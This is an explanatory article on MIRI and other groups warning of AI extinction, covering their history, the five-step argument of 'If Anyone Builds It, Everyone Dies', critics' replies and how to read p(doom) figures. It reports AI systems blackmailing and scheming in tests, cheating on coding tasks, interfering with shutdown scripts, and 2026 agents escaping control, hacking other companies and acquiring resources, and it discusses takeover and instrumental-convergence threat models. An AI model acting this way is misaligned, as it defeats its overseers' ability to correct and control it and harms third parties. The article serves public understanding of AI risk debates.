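# Organisations that warn of extinction from advanced AI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar groups in public debate

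## The organisations and how they came to public advocacy

A small set of organisations warns the press, the public and governments that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill every human being, or that the chance is high enough to take seriously. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with two supporters in 2000. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, and several more groups started between 2022 and 2024, some before ChatGPT's release and some after. Some of the organisations want a halt, meaning an enforced worldwide stop, with no fixed end date, to the development of more capable general AI. Others want a pause, which would end on a set date or once developers met a safety condition, and a few mostly publish research and forecasts.

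In these groups' writing, superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task, including scientific research, persuasion and strategy. MIRI's staff often use "smarter-than-human AI" to mean much the same thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a weaker system, one that roughly matches people across most tasks.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. This is hard because engineers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, but they cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. With a weak system, they can find the fault and train it again. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*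 (2026), that present systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that nobody gets a second attempt at alignment once systems are able to succeed.

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. "Existential risk" also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

### From building superintelligence to fearing it

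MIRI began with nearly the opposite of its present aim. Yudkowsky and his backers Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. ("Singularity" was the futurists' word for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.) As MIRI recalled in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality, which made speed desirable. Yudkowsky dropped the assumption once he looked into what he then called the problem of "Friendly AI", and the institute turned to that problem around 2003. It became known as "alignment" about a decade later.

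Yudkowsky dates his change of course to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 blog post, he wrote that he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration by 2001 but had not slowed down, because he did not really believe that failure was possible. Then he looked back at his 1997 design proposals and concluded that, insofar as they were coherent, they would have ended in disaster. He resolved not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. He was writing six years later, and hindsight may have made the story neater. His rule is close to what MIRI now wants governments to impose on everyone.

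A reader objected in the comments that solving safety first would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a careful project would lose to a careless one. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in the post, saying that researchers find it easy to imagine a rival beating them and hard to imagine their own mistake killing everyone. That observation about psychology doesn't solve the problem of the race. MIRI's later answer is that a halt has to bind all developers at once.

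For most of its first decade in the field, the institute worked on finding an audience. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI gave rise to LessWrong, a community site where much of the later argument about AI risk took place. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky started at Stanford with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Warning about AI was not its main purpose, and the history on MIRI's website lists brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine among its topics alongside AI. Speakers in 2010 included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who that year co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

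### The research years

Singularity University, a Silicon Valley business that teaches executives about new technology, bought the Summit in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. When it announced the new name, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had told it they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

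Along with the new name, MIRI's strategy for that year (MIRI, 2013) brought a larger change: public outreach, which had been a major focus, would get less effort, and the mathematics of Friendly AI would get more. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over its training courses in rational thinking. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the leadership had provisionally decided in mid-2012 to reduce outreach, on condition that the sale of the Summit went through. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI handed most of its remaining public work to others, naming among them the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the newly founded Future of Life Institute.

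MIRI's later move to address the public was therefore partly a return to its earlier work. In 2024 it wrote that it had mostly spent its time on alignment research and on technical audiences. That description fits the previous decade much better than the years of the Summit.

MIRI had two research programmes that decade. From 2013 its staff worked on what they called agent foundations, which covered mathematical questions about any system that pursues goals, such as how it should reason about a world that contains the system itself, or how to design one that lets its makers correct it. In 2017 the leadership grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and added a second, engineering-heavy programme, most of which it kept unpublished. Soares, then executive director, later described its most promising part as a search for new foundations for AI that people could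 align, without relying on gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The rest of the industry was scaling up AI trained this way.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. He could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Progress was also too slow for a field that he thought was working to a deadline. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's leaders already thought most other people's approaches were poor, and the setback did not improve their opinion of them.

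MIRI spent the next two years regrouping and published its background views and a series of written dialogues with other alignment researchers. Their tone was bleak, and Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

A small team's failure on an unusual approach is decent evidence against that approach, but rather weak evidence that nobody can solve alignment. MIRI based the larger claim on its judgement that most of the field was not working on the core difficulties. Some readers of the 2024 update disputed this judgement. One guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, and the history of physics has examples of a field that looked stuck until someone replaced a wrong concept.

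### The decision of 2023

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in an update published in January 2024. The first of its three objectives was policy. MIRI wanted to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding of AI had drastically changed and they could keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. The second objective, communications, was meant to support the policy work. Research would continue, but Bourgon expected it to be a lower priority than the other two.

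MIRI saw poor prospects for both technical research and public advocacy, but it turned to advocacy partly because it had become less hopeful about a technical solution. Research had been slow for years, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, which made it more plausible to them that dangerous AGI needed few or no further advances in algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

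Meanwhile, MIRI had become more hopeful about persuasion. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, and in March he wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI found non-specialists' reactions more reasonable than it had feared. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, spoke publicly about the danger. Hundreds of scientists and public figures, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests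 for their p(doom), slang for the probability a person gives to AI leading to catastrophe. MIRI described all this as a shift in the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can hold without being thought extreme.

Most of this evidence, such as a well-read article and a courteous forum, shows that people will listen to the argument, but not that any government would sign a treaty. MIRI's Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. As a fallback, he proposed that governments unwilling to agree to a moratorium at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

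The leadership still wanted humanity to develop superintelligence eventually, and the update says it would be an enormous tragedy if that never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should first enhance their own intelligence, for example by uploading human minds to computers, and then leave alignment to these smarter people.

Lisa Thiergart, one of the MIRI staff whom Bourgon thanks for comments, said in a footnote that she disagreed with the overall decision. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought that over any longer period MIRI was best at research. In her view, technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision makers in the laboratories, ideally backed by experiments, were scarcer and more useful than philosophical arguments for the general public. Other alignment researchers worried that if MIRI loudly made claims that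 proved overconfident, it might embarrass everyone who wanted AI development to slow down.

MIRI went ahead with the reorganisation, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority, with Bourgon as chief executive and Soares as president. MIRI's communications strategy, published the following month, gave the objective as "Shut it Down". That December, a member of the communications team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI had a new technical governance team, which researched how governments could verify and enforce limits on AI, and was doing much less alignment research than before. The team member also described some work in Washington, within the limits that MIRI's charitable tax status places on lobbying.

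In 2025 MIRI's governance team published a research agenda built around the off switch and drafted an international agreement. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By the summer of 2026, MIRI's website described human extinction as the default outcome and stopping all AI development as the only reasonable response until someone solves the alignment problem. Soares told Exame that the United States and China should treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between those two countries alone would be enough.

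### The other groups

The **Future of Life Institute** took over much of the public work that MIRI had stopped doing. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in March 2014. It has headquarters in Campbell, California, and offices in Washington, Brussels and London, and works on large-scale risks from technology, mainly AI. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In a second statement, in October 2025, it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe.

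Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang started the **Center for AI Safety** in San Francisco in 2022. It does research, trains newcomers to the field and lobbies through a sister organisation. It produced the one-sentence statement of 2023. The center was still provoking arguments in December 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz attacked one of its papers in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. The paper called for removing from AI systems any features that might give them a claim to rights.

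**ControlAI** and **PauseAI** are campaigning groups founded in 2023. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in London to get governments to prohibit superintelligence. It mainly briefs legislators and asks them to state their support publicly. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in Utrecht to seek a global pause on the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. PauseAI is more of a volunteer movement, with national branches and lawful demonstrations.

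Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded **Stop AI** in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. The group wanted a permanent ban and turned to civil disobedience, including blockading the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Two research groups in Berkeley supply much of the material the campaigners use. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the **AI Futures Project** in 2024 after resigning from OpenAI, where he had worked on governance. The group forecasts the course of AI development. *AI 2027*, its best-known work, is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 with two endings, one of which is human extinction. The security specialist Jeffrey Ladish founded **Palisade Research** in 2023. It runs experiments on dangerous AI behaviour and shows the results to policymakers and the public. In one series of experiments in 2025, some models interfered with a script meant to shut them down.

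A person can sign a statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction a priority, or a letter asking for a six-month delay, without sharing MIRI's confidence that extinction is likely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, signed the 2023 letter mainly out of concern about propaganda and similar harms.

### The other parties to the debate

The AI companies are the hardest to classify, because the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and continued building AI. Some of them now favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reported in December 2026 that a second part set out five things AI legislation should include. MIRI considers pacing far from sufficient because it believes a slower race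 would still end in superintelligence.

Opponents of regulation think the danger is remote or that regulation would be worse. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity, according to Exame. His company sells the chips that Soares wants governments to track. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths by delaying or preventing cures and inventions.

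Other critics want more regulation of AI companies but reject the talk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, all of whom objected to the letter. Mitchell said it took many questionable ideas as given, in a way that suited the institute's supporters, while AI systems were already doing harm that the people affected could not ignore.

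## What counts as a pessimistic view of AI

In the debate over extinction, a pessimistic view of AI is the view that building superintelligence with present methods will more likely than not lead to extinction or permanent loss of control. Expecting AI to destroy millions of jobs doesn't count, and neither does putting the chance of extinction at 5% and finding that risk intolerable. In an October 2026 interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, Soares said he was predicting the death of all humans, not mass unemployment. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü covered the interview in *Google mühendisi '10 yıl içinde hepimiz öleceğiz' diyerek kehanetini açıkladı*.

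People who sound similarly pessimistic about AI often disagree about what they fear, how likely they think it is, when and under what conditions they expect it, and what they want governments to do.

Writers are least precise about the outcome. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Philosophers also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia as existential. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, suggest using the term mainly for extinction, since most of the debate is about that. But some pessimistic views don't fit this usage well, such as that of Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate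 breaks containment*, quoted him as expecting that humans will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. This is a pessimistic view, though he did not say that everyone would die.

Pessimists also differ on how AI might cause disaster. A person can fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen and still think alignment is easy. MIRI is mainly concerned that an AI system will pursue its own aims, against human interests, even if nobody misuses it.

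Yudkowsky and Soares have stated the probability of extinction with varying strength. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they write that everyone "will die", and that they don't mean this as hyperbole. Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay of September 2026, called extinction "the most likely outcome". He told Exame to read the book's title like the sentence "if our bus goes off that cliff, we'll die". A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but sensible people stop the bus before they discuss the exact odds. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't specify how likely extinction is, and neither does the bus comparison.

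The title is also a conditional, and Soares pointed out to Exame that nobody has to build it. A dated forecast is a different kind of claim, because it includes a guess about whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether governments will step in. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz noted in November 2026 that forecasts of AI's arrival move later if laboratories or governments act to slow it. Someone can therefore grow more hopeful about the future without thinking the technology any safer. Kraus (2025) recalled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, because humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) was telling donors that the situation was not hopeless, since people could still prevent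 the creation of superintelligence.

### The book's argument in five steps

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if any group, anywhere, built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They don't claim that every possible superintelligence would do so.

1. Someone can build superintelligence.
2. Present methods grow AI systems, and nobody chooses the aims that a system ends up with.
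3. Those aims will differ from human aims.
4. A superintelligence with such aims would prevail over humanity, and humanity would not survive.
5. Engineers do not get a second try.

A reader can find every step likely and still reject the conclusion. To illustrate, if a reader gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). At 95% a step, it is about 77%. Extinction could also happen by another route, so these figures are minimums for its probability. Much of the dispute is therefore over whether the steps are nearly certain or merely plausible.

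### Whether anyone can build it

Soares starts from the companies' stated aims. In the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), he said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had set out to make AI that exceeds people in all mental tasks, not chatbots. His host, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, replied that many people see such talk as publicity aimed at investors.

In *The Problem* (2025), a MIRI introduction to the subject, Rob Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, argued that AI progress has no reason to stop at human level. Once programmers automate a mental task, computers usually end up doing it much better and faster than people. In the board game Go, for example, programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

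The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that this treats intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that later models will eventually surpass humans. His argument does not require a more philosophical definition of intelligence.

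Alexander's reply deals with the complaint about a single quantity, but the objection about experiments is harder to answer. A Go program can play millions of games against itself overnight, but nobody can run millions of drug trials that quickly. That might slow a superintelligence down considerably, although it doesn't show that people could outthink it. According to Sözcü, when Thompson objected that today's best models still make serious mistakes, Soares compared him to a horse watching the first cars and listing what they couldn't yet do.

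Fewer critics inside the field dispute this step than any other. In *More Was Possible*, her unfavourable 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier wrote that AI safety researchers broadly expect systems that match or exceed human intelligence soon if progress continues at its current rate.

### Aims that nobody chose

The book describes modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers choose the training data and the scoring, and gradient descent adjusts the system's parameters to improve its score. Soares told Exame that AI systems learn tendencies and do not follow instructions. Training on hundreds of millions of hard problems strengthens any behaviour that helps solve them, which sometimes includes hoarding resources and cheating.

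Yudkowsky and Soares think the aims of an AI system shaped by gradient descent will be as hard to predict as the results of evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals to reproduce, and it would have been hard to predict that this would produce peacocks with enormous tails and humans who love ice cream.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) showed in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the analogy is weak at an important point. They have a stake in the question, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They wrote that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, which makes it more like learning inside a brain. Such learning is fairly predictable.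 For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Barnett and colleagues think AI developers mostly get what they train for, while Yudkowsky and Soares say "you don't get what you train for".

Evolution is a poor model of training, but it is less clear that this makes a superintelligence possible to align. Engineers can adjust every number in a network, but they do so to improve its outputs on the training examples, and more than one set of aims could produce the same good outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of this argument. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies train the models to sound friendly, so a friendly tone is little evidence of what drives a model.

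Collier had a different complaint. Yudkowsky was already predicting in 2006 that AI would end up with strange values, when he assumed that programmers would write it by hand. His reason then was that its values would shift drastically while it rapidly improved itself. If he still believes that, she wrote, his conclusion doesn't really depend on the fact that engineers now grow AI systems. This suggests that the book could do without an argument it presents as central, though it doesn't show that the second step is false.

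### Whether those aims would differ from human ones

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AI systems already steer in "alien directions". Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests. Several models chose to let a person die in a scenario Anthropic constructed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok praised Hitler, ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and various models drove users into delusion or suicide.

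Barnett and colleagues answered that every item on the list is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and join hate movements. They added that the behaviour is rare. If these systems resemble people, they argued, anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares apparently would, should also accept superintelligent AI of similar moral character. Collier made a similar point about "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and then raged at him. She wrote that jealousy is not an alien motive and that developers have since learned to prevent most such outbursts. When she was writing, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and openly hostile replies were extremely rare.

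Here too, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendliness is weak evidence. They argue that many different goals could lead a system to act friendly in some situations, and that people would not survive if a far more capable system pursued most of those goals as hard as it could. Barnett and colleagues compared this reasoning to suspecting a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everybody, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

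The comparison is good but not quite fair. People trust the colleague partly because they have met thousands of other people, who share the colleague's biology and upbringing. Nobody has similar knowledge about AI systems, though someone who thinks that training AI on human writing provides it will side with Barnett and colleagues. When a reader reposted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought the word "alien" was a red herring, because an ordinary selfish person who became superintelligent would be dangerous too.

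Barnett and colleagues' larger charge is that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or that companies would find it easy to make them behave in a friendly way, and afterwards they said the new evidence had always been compatible with their theory. Collier agreed, saying that the book includes facts only when they help its case. Another commenter on the forum replied that a valid chain of reasoning about future systems can't be dismissed for lack of experiments on present ones. That's true of valid reasoning, but the third step is a claim about what a particular training method tends to produce, so it ought to have some consequences that people can check on weaker systems.

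*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, reviewed events since its publication. In March 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other companies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien described swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and get access to the internet.

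This fits the book's account of how training strengthens cheating and hoarding, and it makes the claim that developers simply patch such problems from one version to the next look too optimistic. It is weaker evidence of alien aims. Barnett and colleagues had already listed reward hacking, in which a system finds illegitimate ways to score well, among the most plausible future risks, and agents that break rules to do well on a task are doing something similar. They had also written that people "rarely, if ever" catch an AI system plotting to kill everyone. According to the anniversary post, agents stole access and broke into computers during the summer, which is serious but is not a plot to kill everyone.

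### A contest with humanity

In the book's fifth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep people around, because a future full of flourishing human beings isn't the most efficient way to achieve some strange purpose. The machine need not hate anyone; Soares told Exame that competing with people for the same resources would be enough. Philosophers call part of this reasoning instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any final goal does better if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal from being changed.

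Collier listed five objections answered in that chapter: humans might be useful to the AI, or good trading partners, or good pets; some altered kind of human might be useful to it; or it might not care enough to kill anybody. She thought some of the answers were good and others less convincing, and that all of them could have been given in 2008.

Other critics doubt that an advanced AI would defeat humanity. The security expert Zack Korman told Liron Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, that humanity could "trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". Swoboda and colleagues cite a more careful version of the argument by the AI researcher Blake Richards and co-authors, who argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and buildings, and so would want to preserve humanity, as people want to preserve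 plants that make oxygen. They said that only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and that humanity could decide not to build one.

Shapira asked Korman to imagine a billion such minds, each working ten times as fast as a person. Swoboda and colleagues replied to Richards that a superintelligence, which by definition plans and persuades far better than people do, would probably find ways to get resources without human help, for example by making money on financial markets or manipulating public opinion. If "superintelligence" already means a system that beats humans at strategy, persuasion and invention, the fourth step is almost true by definition, and the real question is whether anyone can build such a system. Korman's Einsteins are only very clever, so he and MIRI are partly arguing about different machines. But making money and persuading people are not the same as running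 power stations and chip factories without human workers, so Richards's point about dependence keeps some force as long as those jobs need people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the framing altogether. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will be transformative over decades, as electricity was, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system gets power over important matters when people grant it. They expect people to do so only after the system has proved reliable in less important settings. They favour policies that make society more resilient, rather than drastic restrictions on AI.

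Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system that only appeared to share human aims would also pass the early tests, so a good record in unimportant work would not prove much. They can also point out that nobody at OpenAI gave the agents of 2026 permission to attack other companies. But those agents broke into computer systems, which is far short of taking power from governments and armies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that poor security is a familiar problem with familiar remedies.

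### No second try

Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe by building them, watching them fail and improving the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares say this will not work for superintelligence, because engineers can test their ideas only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. They argue that those ideas must then keep a more powerful system from ever trying to do either, because it would succeed.

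Collier disputes that there is a sharp gap between powerless AI systems and ones that could take over the world, as do Barnett and colleagues, who see a long continuum between the two. They give Microsoft as an example of something in the middle, since nobody can easily shut it down but it can't conquer anyone. They argue that AI systems will spend time in this middle region, where people can observe and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Korman likewise expects disasters short of extinction, after which people would act. Collier points out that even *AI 2027*, a scenario she considers relatively extreme, has several competing AI systems growing more dangerous over a period of years, with plenty of chances to catch them.

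Collier argues that the claim that there is only one try depends on fast takeoff, a rapid, sharp jump from below human ability to far above it, which the book barely mentions and never defends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. He replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. In the online supplement, he and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons and say it doesn't matter much whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once fully grown "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

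Barnett and colleagues retorted that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows what makes them safer. The comparison still shows what Yudkowsky's argument depends on. Slow growth helps only if a system's good behaviour while it is too weak to win predicts how it will behave once it could win. Slow growth gives developers years of useful practice if they learn to read a system's aims, or if aims instilled early persist, but they learn much less if the system behaves well only because it is weak. Neither side has evidence that settles this, which is a large part of why careful people reach such different probabilities. This step in Yudkowsky's argument looks weaker than its proponents' confidence suggests, because it needs the lessons from all the intermediate systems to fail, including those from AI that is nearly superintelligent.

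Some opportunities to intervene come before superintelligence exists. In 2019, Pinker dismissed the prospect of an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" with the advice "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues classify this as an argument against worrying, although MIRI advocates the same policy. Pinker seems to assume that people will follow the advice voluntarily, while Yudkowsky and Soares, judging by what AI companies are doing, think it will take a law.

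### What individuals' numbers mean

Most people first heard these probabilities in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and added his own estimate, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Journalists then compared his estimate with older ones. The next month, Soares gave Thompson a much higher figure, as Business Today reported in *'AI could end humanity in...'*.

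| Person | Outcome | Probability | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Humans are no longer around | More than 50% | Ten years | Business Today |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Ten years | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 10% | Twenty years | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | 10–20% | None given | Axios |
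| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | "The existential threat" | More than 50% | None given | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None given | Axios |

Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% are estimates of different things. Amodei's figure is for things going really, really badly, which could happen without human extinction, so his probability of extinction is presumably lower than 25%. He also gave no date. Hinton's three figures can't all be answers to the same question. He gave 10% as the figure he would tell governments, and "existential threat" may have covered more than extinction. None of these figures is a measured frequency. As Axios observed, people in a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas the public hear it as they would hear an engineer's estimate that an aeroplane will crash.

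None of the figures in the table states a condition, and the definition of a pessimistic view depends on one. If superintelligence is the only way AI could kill everyone, then:

chance of extinction within ten years = chance that someone builds superintelligence and it has time to act × chance that it then kills everyone

Soares's figure passes the test. It is the product of two probabilities and exceeds 50%, so he must think that superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive within the decade and, if it does, more likely than not to kill everyone. If he puts the chance of it killing everyone at 90%, he must put the chance of it arriving above 55%. IBTimes UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* that he also told Thompson he doesn't think extinction is inevitable. This is consistent with his figure, since governments could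 still make superintelligence less likely to arrive within the decade.

Hubinger's 10% is much harder to interpret. Suppose Ana gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years and a 12% chance that it then kills everyone, while Ben gives a 12% chance that someone builds it in that time and a 90% chance that it then kills everyone. Both people's estimates imply about an 11% chance of extinction from superintelligence built within ten years.

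| Within ten years (invented numbers) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence | 90% | 12% |
| It kills everyone, if someone builds it | 12% | 90% |
| Extinction | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Superintelligence, and people survive | 79.2% | 1.2% |
| No superintelligence | 10% | 88% |

Only Ben holds a pessimistic view, since Ana expects humanity to survive superintelligence. A journalist would still put them in the same camp, because both would give their p(doom) as "about 11% in ten years".

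They would want different policies too. Suppose governments could enforce a perfect ten-year ban on superintelligence. Ben would readily support it, because it would remove a 10.8% chance of extinction and he would lose only a 1.2% chance of a superintelligence that people survive. The choice would be harder for Ana, who would lose a 79.2% chance of one, with whatever cures and wealth it might bring, to avoid the same danger. She might still favour the ban if she thought extinction more than about seven times as bad as a safe superintelligence would be good, or if she thought the ban would only delay the benefits.

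Safety research looks better to Ana than to Ben. If it could cut the chance that superintelligence, once built, kills everyone by six percentage points, Ana's estimate of the extinction risk would fall from 10.8% to 5.4%, and Ben's from 10.8% to about 10.1%. Ben would also want a lasting ban, because he thinks superintelligence will probably not have arrived by the end of the ten years and will be just as deadly when it does.

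Hubinger's published figure fits either of them. Soares has described the view that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction as a "slightly weaker version" of his own. The difference between the two views may well seem slight to someone who wants the race to stop, but a person who puts the chance at exactly 10% thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and could sensibly spend a career trying to improve those odds from inside an AI company.

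### Halt, pause, ban and pacing

A halt is the most restrictive remedy proposed, though it would not stop all work on AI. IBTimes UK reported that Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and researchers to work on specialised ones, for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. Collier connected the low limit to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that an AI able to rewrite its own code would need little hardware. People who expect slower progress see much less reason for such a strict limit, and she wrote that mainstream safety organisations think it would be impossible to implement and would ruin the world economy if it were implemented.

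In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, which would have ended whether or not anyone had learned anything. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. According to Mowshowitz, he thought in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Someone would have to judge when alignment and security were good enough, and if the standard is strict enough, the pause may last as long as a halt. Under MIRI's proposed halt, development could resume after a drastic change in human understanding of AI. The two proposals differ more in scope than in how long they might last, because a halt has to bind the whole world, while one company or country can pause by itself.

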